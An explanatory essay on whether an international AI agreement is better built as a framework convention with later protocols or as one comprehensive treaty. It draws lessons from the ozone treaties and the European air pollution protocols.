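# Framework Convention with Protocols or One Comprehensive Treaty: Two Designs for an International AI Agreement

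## How the two treaty designs work

States can regulate a hard problem by treaty in two ways. They can first agree on a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions, and negotiate the specific duties later in separate treaties called protocols. Or they can negotiate a comprehensive treaty, which contains the specific duties, and usually the rules for verifying them, from the start. Governments used the first design to protect the ozone layer, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits in 1987. They used the second for the law of the sea, most of which they settled in one very large treaty in 1982.

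The choice is now a practical one for artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, a European organisation concerned mainly with human rights, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Researchers have since proposed wider frameworks, as well as treaties that would immediately put strict limits on AI development. Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new international AI institutions do not address treaty design. This omission is odd, because treaties usually take years to make and AI capabilities change within months.

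### From a mandate to a binding rule

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for making and changing treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the parties call it. International organisations can also make treaties. A treaty's title normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. "Convention" is the usual name for a formal treaty open to many states, so a framework convention is as much a treaty as any other.

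Negotiations usually start with a mandate, an international body's decision to open talks on a subject. For tobacco, the mandate was a resolution of the World Health Assembly, in which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet. The resolution created one body to negotiate a framework convention and possible protocols, and a working group to prepare drafts for it (WHO, 2000). Negotiators then exchange drafts with the disputed passages in square brackets. According to a United Nations review of treaty-making, experts met twice to revise the text of the Kuwait Convention, a marine pollution treaty of the 1970s, and bracketed whatever they could not agree on. Governments then took the remaining disputes to a conference of plenipotentiaries, envoys with authority to conclude a treaty.

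If the conference succeeds, it ends with adoption, the act that fixes the text. States often adopt by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects, so in practice one state can block a decision. If a conference has not agreed on a voting rule, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, according to *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters. Some treaties combine the two methods for later decisions. Under the 2000 protocol on human trafficking, for instance, the parties must try for consensus on any amendment but may adopt it by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, so one state cannot block its adoption.

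States usually consent to be bound by a treaty through ratification, when they deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. Adopting the treaty does not oblige them to do what it requires, and signing it usually doesn't either. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that never signed can become bound by accession. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that a treaty will bind anyone.

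A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, and the negotiators choose the condition for that. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state on an annexed list, so any one of them can block it. Other treaties set a condition based on economic weight, and the condition can prove too hard to meet. Of the six successive cocoa agreements that states concluded from 1972 on, five had not definitively entered into force by 2003.

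### The framework convention and its protocols

Framework conventions have no legal definition and no fixed model (Matz-Lück 2009, *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*). The 1969 Vienna Convention has no separate rules for them because states developed the technique only afterwards, mainly for environmental problems. These conventions all set out objectives, some broad commitments and a general system of governance, and leave the detailed rules and targets to other agreements.

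Villalobos and Maas break this down into three kinds of clause:

- Clauses on aims state the objectives of the convention and of the whole family of agreements that may grow out of it.
- Clauses on general duties commit the parties to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies and strategies, towards those aims.
- Clauses on institutions create the machinery for the second stage. The main organ is usually a conference of the parties (COP), the regular meeting of the member states, which reviews the treaty and may adopt protocols or amendments. A secretariat does the administrative work.

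A framework convention is binding law, though people often describe it as a declaration of intent. Its general duties bind every party from the day it enters into force, even if no protocol is ever adopted. Villalobos and Maas stress that these duties also bind each party separately, so a government must carry them out even if other governments do not.

A government that does nothing about a general obligation to take measures is in breach of it. If the government does a little, it is much harder to fault, because the text contains no figure or date to measure its efforts against. General duties tend to set a minimum but no maximum, so ambitious governments can legislate far beyond what is required, while reluctant ones can do the minimum and put off the rest.

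The specific duties normally come in protocols. Diplomats use that word for several kinds of instrument, but here it means a separate treaty whose specific obligations put the framework convention's general aims into effect. A protocol needs its own adoption, ratifications and entry into force, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A state can thus belong to the convention and stay out of every protocol. The reverse is rarely possible, because most protocols admit only parties to the parent convention. Some frameworks also leave detail to national law. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) quotes a definition that allows either protocols or national law to supply the detail.

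According to *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), the premise of regulating in two stages is that splitting the obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces advances the overall goal. States that cannot yet agree on numerical limits may still agree that there is a problem and that they will keep meeting about it. The delay gives scientists time to reduce the uncertainty, so the eventual protocol may be better informed than one written at the outset. A standing conference of the parties (COP) also assures each party of a seat when protocols are negotiated, which matters to governments that fear a small group of states will write the rules without them.

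Whether a framework convention makes later protocols quicker to negotiate is disputed. According to the UN's reference guide, protocols under a framework make treaty-making simpler and faster. Matz-Lück disagrees, arguing that protocols fall under the same law as other treaties and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible. The record supports her at least in showing no general rule that protocols come quickly. States concluded the ozone protocol less than three years after the convention, but the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force in 1993 and its first two protocols followed in 2003 and 2014. A convention spares negotiators the work of setting up a forum and deciding whom to invite, but it does not ensure that they will agree.

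Matz-Lück makes a more troubling argument, which Villalobos and Maas take up. Having to fall back on a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, and whatever kept specific duties out of the convention will probably still be there when states begin negotiating a protocol. The danger is an empty framework, a convention that is in force but whose specific obligations are never adopted, or are too weak or adopted too late to matter.

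### Comprehensive treaties, packages and hybrids

A comprehensive treaty is meant to contain all the rules needed to regulate its subject, so regulation does not depend on states agreeing to protocols later. A state that ratifies the treaty accepts all its rules at once, apart from any it can lawfully exclude. Governments therefore know before they join what they and, just as important, their rivals will have to do. This may be why the design is common in arms control. Villalobos and Maas note that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to spell out their implementation in far more detail than framework conventions do, and cite the duty to accept safeguards in the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

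A comprehensive treaty binds no one until negotiators have settled the hardest questions, and they have to settle them well. States working under pressure may write a poor text, and because multilateral treaties are notoriously difficult to amend, they may be stuck with it for decades. This is probably the most serious objection to the design for a technology whose risks are still unclear.

A treaty is comprehensive because of what it covers, however it was negotiated. States often negotiate comprehensive treaties as a package deal, in which nothing is agreed until everything is and they must accept the result as a whole. The law of the sea is the standard example. A government that dislikes the rule on one subject can accept it in return for a rule it wants on another. Such a bargain can easily fail if states can make reservations, which are declarations that exclude or alter particular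 provisions for the state making them. Each government could then keep its gains and use reservations to escape its concessions. Negotiators of a package therefore have good reason to prohibit reservations, as the law of treaties lets them do.

Under the piecemeal approach, states regulate one part of a larger problem as it stands at the time and provide no mechanism for further agreements. Several such treaties can address the same problem without any institution to connect them. A piecemeal treaty may be as detailed as a comprehensive one. They differ in how much of the problem they cover, which depends on how the problem is defined. The test-ban treaty, for example, covers nuclear explosions comprehensively but is only one part of nuclear disarmament. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons might cover its own subject completely and leave nearly everything else about AI unregulated. Villalobos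 and Maas compare the framework convention only with the piecemeal approach, so in their account the detailed weapons treaties count as piecemeal.

The framework convention and the comprehensive treaty are best thought of as two ends of a scale, with many treaties in between. A hybrid convention sets detailed duties where states already agree and general duties, to be specified later, where they do not. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules for moving waste across borders but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas want a hybrid for AI too. One can place a treaty on the scale by how many specific duties its main text contains when it enters into force. The title is a poor guide, since negotiators can write detailed obligations into a treaty they call a framework.

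### Four measures for comparing treaties

**Time** is the period from the mandate to the first specific binding duty. Counting from adoption instead would make a comprehensive treaty look faster than it is, because its negotiators spend years arguing before adoption, while those working on a framework spend many of theirs afterwards. Counting from one entry into force to the next can make a framework look faster than it is. The ozone protocol entered into force only four months after its convention, although it was adopted more than two years after the convention was.

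**Depth** is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, so it cannot be judged from the text alone. A strict numerical limit is shallow if every party was going to meet it anyway, and a mild-looking duty to report may be deep for a government that has always kept the subject secret. Estimating depth requires guessing what states would have done without the treaty, and people who know a case well can disagree about that.

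**Participation** means how many states a treaty binds, and which ones. It includes states that have ratified or acceded to the treaty, but not those that have only signed it, and must be counted separately for each protocol. When a few states cause most of a problem, which states join matters more than how many.

**Ease of later change** depends on which part of a treaty needs changing. An amendment formally alters a treaty's provisions and generally binds only the states that accept it, so two versions of the same treaty can be in force at once. The United Nations handbook on final clauses gives an example. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment to enlarge its supervising committee from ten experts to eighteen. It entered into force in 2002, after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. On a strict reading, the committee then had eighteen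 members for those states and ten for the rest, but the parties treated the change as binding on everyone. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, the Secretary-General calculates a two-thirds threshold from the number of parties at the time of acceptance, so new parties can increase the number of acceptances needed.

Annexes, the parts of a treaty that hold technical detail, are often easier to change than the main text because drafters can give them a simpler procedure. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, a new annex takes effect after one year for every party that has not objected in writing. A 1958 agreement on vehicle parts had a faster rule when the UN published its handbook in 2003. An amendment to one of its technical regulations could enter into force five months after the Secretary-General circulated it, provided that no country applying the regulation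 objected within the first three months.

However, a single objection was enough to defeat the vehicle amendment. Under the Rotterdam Convention, too, one government can keep a substance off Annex III, the list of chemicals subject to trade controls, because the parties can change the list only by consensus. Procedures like these are quick for uncontroversial changes but may not help at all with contested ones.

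## Ozone: a general convention followed by binding cuts within three years

The ozone agreements are the standard example of a framework convention that led quickly to strict rules. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 followed the Vienna Convention of March 1985 by two and a half years, and states have repeatedly tightened its cuts since. Governments tried to repeat the sequence for climate change in the 1990s, so it matters how much the two-stage design contributed to the strict ozone rules.

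Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. CFCs were cheap, stable gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. For a decade nobody could confirm the damage by measurement. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost. In 1984 it estimated only 2–4%, so the danger appeared to be shrinking while diplomats were negotiating.

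### The failed protocol and the Vienna Convention

In May 1981, the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) decided to have legal and technical experts draft a framework convention. The experts first met in January 1982. The Nordic countries soon proposed binding limits on CFCs as well, and the negotiators ended up working on a convention and a protocol at the same time.

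The protocol failed because each camp proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and some of the Nordic countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community had capped its CFC production capacity and proposed a worldwide cap. European factories had plenty of spare capacity, so their output could have grown for years under the European plan. The spray-can plan left out refrigeration, foams and solvents, where use was rising. Each proposal required little change from its sponsors but would have been costly for the other side. By early 1985 the negotiators had found no compromise, so they took only the convention to the final conference in Vienna.

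The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that are likely to harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer. Within their means, they must cooperate in research, exchange information and adopt national measures against activities found to be harmful. The convention also created a conference of the parties and a secretariat, and set out how states would adopt protocols and amendments. CFCs appear only in an annex on research, among substances that scientists thought might affect ozone. The convention contains no figure or date for reducing any chemical, so a government could have ratified it in 1985 and gone on producing CFCs as before.

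In a resolution on CFCs, included in the *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985), the conference also asked UNEP to continue work on a protocol, called for a workshop on how CFC production and emissions might develop, and authorised UNEP to convene a diplomatic conference, if possible in 1987. It urged states to control their emissions as far as practicable in the meantime. The resolution was not binding, but unlike the convention's duties, it named a group of chemicals and gave a date.

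### What states agreed in Montreal

Two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". UNEP held its workshops in 1986. That September DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would support international limits, and formal talks resumed in December. The United States then asked for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. The European Community at first would accept little more than a freeze, but the two sides settled on a 50% cut.

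The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers. Each gas has a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, that expresses the damage done by a kilogram of it compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Halon 1301 has a weight of ten. To work out its total for a group of gases, a government multiplies the tonnage of each gas by its weight and adds up the results. It can therefore choose which gases in the group to cut first. The *Montreal Protocol* in its 1987 wording defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and it set these limits for developed countries:

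- From July 1989, consumption of the five CFCs could not exceed its 1986 level.
- From July 1993, it could not exceed 80% of that level.
- From July 1998, it could not exceed 50%, unless a two-thirds majority representing two thirds of the parties' consumption decided otherwise.
- From 1992, consumption of the three halons could not exceed its 1986 level.

Production had similar limits, but factories could make an extra 10–15%, mainly to supply developing countries. Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

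The trade rules made it costly to stay out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the Protocol's entry into force. From 1993 a party could no longer deduct its exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, so every tonne it sold to them counted against its own allowance. The parties were also to list products that contained the chemicals, such as air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-parties. A state outside the Protocol could avoid these restrictions if a meeting of the parties found that it was respecting the limits.

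To enter into force, the Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986, so small consumers could not bring it into force alone. It took effect on 1 January 1989. The freeze, its first specific limit, began about eight years after UNEP's mandate. The familiar figure of less than three years covers only the time between adoption of the convention and adoption of the Protocol.

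### Adjustments and amendments

The Protocol's most original feature is the adjustment, a decision that tightens existing limits for every party without a new ratification. It works as follows:

1. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
2. A party proposes a change to the limits, and the secretariat circulates the text at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
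3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Since 1992 it has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies the parties, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months later.

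Article 2(9)(d), reproduced in the treaty record for *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes these decisions "binding on all Parties." A government that opposed an adjustment is still bound by it, unlike one that objects to a new annex under the Rotterdam Convention. A government that could not accept the new limits would have to leave the Protocol, lose its vote and face the trade restrictions.

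An adjustment can change only the amounts, dates and weights for chemicals that the Protocol already controls. The parties have used amendments, which still need ratification, to add chemicals or new kinds of duty. They often adopt both at one meeting, as they did in Montreal in September 1997. According to a United Nations notice, the adjustments from that meeting were due to enter into force automatically after six months. The amendment had to wait for ratifications and took more than two years. If a state has never ratified the amendment covering a chemical, it has no limit on that chemical for an adjustment to tighten.

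In effect, each government consents in advance to obligations it has not yet seen. Governments probably accepted this because the power is narrow and the voting rules protect the main groups of states. They have never had to use the vote. When two candidates competed for a committee seat in July 2026, delegates heard that a vote would mark the first time in the Protocol's 40-year history that the parties had failed to reach consensus, according to UNEP's record of the meeting. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

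National courts may also decline to enforce rules that a treaty body makes after ratification, even if those rules bind the country internationally. In 2006, for example, a US appeals court held that a decision of the parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, however.

### From London to Kigali

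Under the 1987 schedule, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising, only more slowly, so the parties began tightening the schedule almost at once. In London in June 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) entered into force in March 1991, just over eight months later, while the amendment adopted at the same meeting took until August 1992. In Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties moved the CFC phase-out forward again, to 1996. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, that adjustment bound all parties from 22 September 1993. An adjustment adopted in December 1995 also took eight months to enter into force, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

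| Meeting | Main changes by adjustment | Main changes by amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons phased out by 2000 (in force March 1991) | More CFCs and two chlorinated solvents added; Multilateral Fund created (August 1992) |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons phased out by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 (September 1993) | HCFCs and methyl bromide added (June 1994) |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower ceiling on HCFCs (August 1996) | None |
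| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide phased out by 2005 (June 1998) | Import and export licences required (November 1999) |
| Beijing, 1999 | Less production allowed for supply to developing countries (July 2000) | Limits on HCFC production; one new chemical (February 2002) |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out brought forward ten years (May 2008) | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs added (January 2019) |

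The phase-out dates in the table apply to developed countries, and some essential uses are exempt. HCFCs are weaker ozone-destroying gases that industry adopted as the first replacements for CFCs. HFCs, the next replacements, contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali the parties used an ozone treaty to control a climate problem that their own earlier rules had helped to create. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The parties are making these cuts while they finish phasing out HCFCs, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes.

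### Recovery of the ozone layer

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Ozone recovers much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), part of a series that UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sponsor every four years, found that atmospheric levels of the controlled substances were still falling. It projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats those dates and adds that the substances have declined by about a third in the Antarctic stratosphere since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. The executive summary of the next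 edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already available, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, WMO (2026) reports. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. NOAA's scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

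The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals, although governments must report the amounts. Reimann and colleagues (2026) found that emissions from this use are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators assumed that very little of the feedstock would escape when they wrote the exemption.

### Why the ozone agreements worked

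Some economists doubt that the original Protocol required much of anyone. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFCs were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. American figures make this believable. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites a US government estimate that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, chiefly from avoided skin cancers. The cuts would still have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits if it had made them alone, so it had good reason to make them even without a treaty. But these figures are for one rich country with a large fair-skinned population, and they don't explain why nearly every other state joined or why developing countries later gave up CFCs too.

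It helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. Regulators knew whom to regulate, and these companies were also the most likely to sell any replacement. A producer that expected controls at home would want its foreign competitors to face the same ones, which gave DuPont a commercial reason to support a treaty.

In 1987, alternatives to CFC spray cans existed, but substitutes for CFC refrigerants were not ready. Chemists knew of promising compounds, but companies had yet to test them fully or produce them in quantity. DuPont had cut back its research on new refrigerants around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. Once limits on CFCs were certain, substitutes had a market, and as they became cheaper, it was easier for countries to agree on a phase-out in 1990 and 1992. The availability of substitutes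 therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the first cut, and it was partly a result of the Protocol.

Timing also complicates the role of the ozone hole. Farman's discovery alarmed the public before Montreal, but scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, maintained that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions for that reason. The decisive measurements from research aircraft came out about two weeks after the signing. Newspaper coverage very likely affected the delegates anyway, but confirmed damage can only have influenced the later decisions, probably strongly.

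American pressure made the first cut larger than the European Community wanted. The US government was under pressure from a lawsuit by environmental groups and from members of Congress who threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not act. It had also pressed for controls before the Vienna Convention, but failed. By 1987, however, it was asking for cuts that would also fall on its own industry, which no longer opposed them.

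The trade measures and the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, best explain why countries joined. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions removed the advantage of staying out and stopped production from moving to non-parties. The argument is persuasive but hard to test, because almost every country joined and the parties rarely had to apply the restrictions. It also doesn't explain why China and India, which had large home markets, stayed out in 1987 despite the restrictions, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting had created the Fund. The parties still bargain hardest over the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026, after talks that ran into the early hours, they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

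The two-stage design deserves less credit than any of these. The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after states had adopted the Protocol, so its conference of the parties had no part in the negotiations. UNEP ran them under a resolution that its governing council could have passed without a convention. A conflict between two industrial blocs had blocked a protocol in 1985. Contrary to Matz-Lück's warning, this obstacle did not persist after states adopted the convention, but it disappeared because companies and governments changed their positions for reasons that had almost nothing to do with the convention's text.

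The convention did save some work, because the Protocol's drafters could take over its clauses on amendments, disputes and membership and spend 1987 negotiating over chemicals. Governments had also already accepted in a treaty that the ozone layer needed protection, even though the evidence was thin, which may have made it awkward to refuse further talks. The convention's research duties still matter, because scientists can only detect forbidden emissions where someone is measuring the air, but at the 2026 meeting the parties could not agree on the arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. Without the convention, states would probably still have concluded a CFC treaty in the late 1980s, perhaps a year or so later.

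Much more of the success depends on the adjustment procedure, which within a few years turned a 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out. States put this procedure in the Protocol, alongside the limits. It does not need a framework convention, so negotiators could write the same procedure into a comprehensive treaty.

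## Air pollution in Europe and the Mediterranean Sea: many protocols under one convention

The ozone parties did much of their tightening within a single protocol. Two older framework conventions grew by adding protocols. The convention on air pollution in Europe and North America added eight, and the convention on the Mediterranean Sea added seven. These fifteen protocols are evidence of how quickly governments accept specific duties once a framework exists.

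### The 1979 air convention and its monitoring network

In the 1960s scientists began to connect the acidification of Scandinavian lakes with sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories elsewhere in Europe. The gas can travel thousands of kilometres before it comes down as acid. Several governments doubted the link until new studies confirmed it between 1972 and 1977. In November 1979, 32 countries signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. The signatories came from both sides of the Cold War. The convention entered into force in March 1983, after 24 ratifications.

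The parties to the 1979 convention promised very little. In the text published by InforMEA, a United Nations treaty database, they "shall endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. They must also develop policies against it, using the best available technology that is "economically feasible". The convention sets no limit or deadline for any pollutant. It does not contain the word "protocol", so a government signing in 1979 had no formal notice that binding cuts would follow.

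The convention is much more specific about measurement. It builds on EMEP, a monitoring programme that existed in 1979. Governments run measuring stations on their own territory and exchange emissions figures for each square of a map grid, starting with sulphur dioxide. EMEP's modellers combine these figures with weather data to estimate how much pollution each country sends to every other. They must make their methods available for review, so a government that dislikes the result can examine how they reached it.

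The first protocol, in 1984, arranged funding for this work. Each party must pay a percentage of the total cost, and 41 had joined by June 2004, as Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) report in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*.

### From equal cuts to critical loads

The parties then addressed one pollutant after another, a sequence that Isaksen (2018) traces in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*. The fourth protocol covers volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which are vapours from solvents and fuels that help to form ozone near the ground, where it damages crops.

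| Protocol | Subject | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1984 | EMEP | 1988 | Share the cost of monitoring |
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulphur | 1987 | Cut by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | 1991 | Return to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
| Geneva, 1991 | VOCs | 1997 | Choose one of three targets, usually a 30% cut by 1999 |
| Oslo, 1994 | Sulphur | 1998 | Stay under a national ceiling, different for each country |
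| Aarhus, 1998 | Heavy metals | 2003 | Reduce emissions of lead, cadmium and mercury |
| Aarhus, 1998 | Persistent organic pollutants | 2003 | Ban or restrict listed chemicals |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | Sulphur, nitrogen oxides, VOCs and ammonia | 2005 | Stay under national ceilings for all four |

The Helsinki Protocol took effect nearly eight years after states adopted the convention. It required every party to cut either its total sulphur emissions or the sulphur crossing its borders by 30%. A flat percentage is easy to negotiate because it looks fair and needs no calculation. But it is a crude way to protect lakes, because a tonne of sulphur does far less harm in the Atlantic than on thin Norwegian soil. It also ignores that cutting emissions costs more in some countries than in others. Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom did not sign.

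For the Oslo Protocol the negotiators worked from critical loads. A critical load is the largest deposit of a pollutant that an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm, as far as scientists know. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists map the critical loads of soils and lakes across Europe. Soils over granite can neutralise little acid, and soils over limestone a great deal.
2. EMEP's model estimates how much each country contributes to the deposit in every grid square.
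3. Economists estimate what further cuts would cost in each country.
4. A computer model searches for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would reach a chosen environmental target.
5. Governments bargain over their ceilings with these results in front of them.

No affordable plan would have brought deposits below the critical load everywhere, so the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap. The resulting duties varied widely. Germany accepted a cut of 83% from 1980 levels by 2000 and the United Kingdom one of 80% by 2010, while the ceiling for Greece was higher than its 1980 emissions. All four countries that had stayed out of Helsinki signed. The new method probably helped persuade them, but British electricity companies were already replacing coal with gas.

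The Gothenburg Protocol extended the approach to four pollutants and three kinds of damage: acidification, excess nitrogen in soil and water, and ground-level ozone. Nitrogen oxides contribute to all three, so countries spend less on cuts if they plan them together than if they plan each one separately.

In 2012 the parties amended the protocol to cover fine particles and set new emission cuts for 2020. The amended version entered into force only in October 2019, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate protocol*. The new targets became binding under the protocol less than three months before the start of the year in which governments had to meet them. An adjustment like those made under the ozone protocol would have taken effect within months.

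The parties are now revising the protocol again. In December 2025 they agreed to calculate national targets that would halve the harm to health and ecosystems across the region between 2015 and 2040, according to AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*. They have not decided whether "halving" refers to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. Choosing the most sensitive would require much larger cuts, especially in ammonia from farms. The parties also disagree about how binding the technical rules on ammonia should be, and the United Kingdom wants only voluntary guidance.

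AirClim, an environmental group, expects no agreement before the end of 2027. Slides from TFEIP, the convention's task force on emission inventories, give December 2028 as a suggested finish date. According to the slides, the parties are to decide on the process at their next session, which the United Nations' *Session Program* lists for 7–10 December 2026. If ratification takes as long as it did last time, the new limits will not bind anyone until the mid-2030s.

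### Whether the protocols reduced emissions

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% since the 1990s, according to Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute, and the parties to the Helsinki Protocol met its target. Neither fact shows that the protocols caused much of the reduction, because other changes also cut emissions. France was building nuclear power stations for its own reasons. In 1983, two years before the Helsinki Protocol, West Germany ordered large power stations to clean their smoke because it was alarmed about its forests. Much of eastern Europe's heavy industry collapsed after 1989.

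Early studies credited the Helsinki Protocol with cutting sulphur emissions more than countries would have done without it. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) objected that governments choose whether to join, and those already reducing sulphur are the most likely to join. Using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, they tried to separate the protocol's effect from differences between the countries that ratified it and those that did not. Countries that ratified had made significant cuts, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect. In 2010 Helen Naughton studied 16 countries and also found no effect from either sulphur protocol, although the Sofia Protocol did seem to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides. Espen Bratberg and colleagues had estimated in 2005 that these emissions fell about 2.1% a year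 faster in countries that ratified Sofia.

Aakvik and Tjøtta reached different conclusions in two versions of the same paper. In both, they studied 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and compared the change in emissions among ratifiers with the change among non-ratifiers (a difference-in-differences design). In 2007 they estimated that the Helsinki Protocol had reduced sulphur emissions by about 3% a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4%. In the version published in 2011, they found no significant effect of either protocol.

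The likely reason is that the two models treated each country's own trend differently. The 2007 model gave every country a constant underlying growth rate, while the 2011 model allowed that rate to drift, so the trend could curve. If a country's emissions rose in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, a curved trend fits them quite well without any effect from a protocol. But if a protocol had helped to slow or reverse the growth, the 2011 model would count its effect as part of the trend.

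Isaksen reran the 2011 design and concluded that the trends had indeed absorbed most of the effect. Her own method builds a "synthetic" twin for each ratifying country, a weighted average of countries outside the protocol. She chooses the weights so that the twin's past emissions match the real country's as closely as possible. The estimated effect in year *t* is then

*effect(t) = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … ]*

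where *Y* is the ratifying country's emissions per person, *Y₁*, *Y₂* and so on are those of the comparison countries, and the weights *w* add up to one. She sets every country's emissions to 100 in the year before the starting date. Her data cover the whole world from 1970 to 2008, so she could draw on comparison countries outside Europe, and she left out Germany and most of the former communist states because of the upheaval there.

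On average, sulphur emissions in countries that ratified Helsinki were 23% below those of their twins after five years and 22% below after ten. The gaps were 11% and 18% for nitrogen oxides under Sofia, and 15% and 20% for VOCs under the 1991 Geneva Protocol. Isaksen's published 2020 article also finds that all three protocols cut emissions well below what they would otherwise have been.

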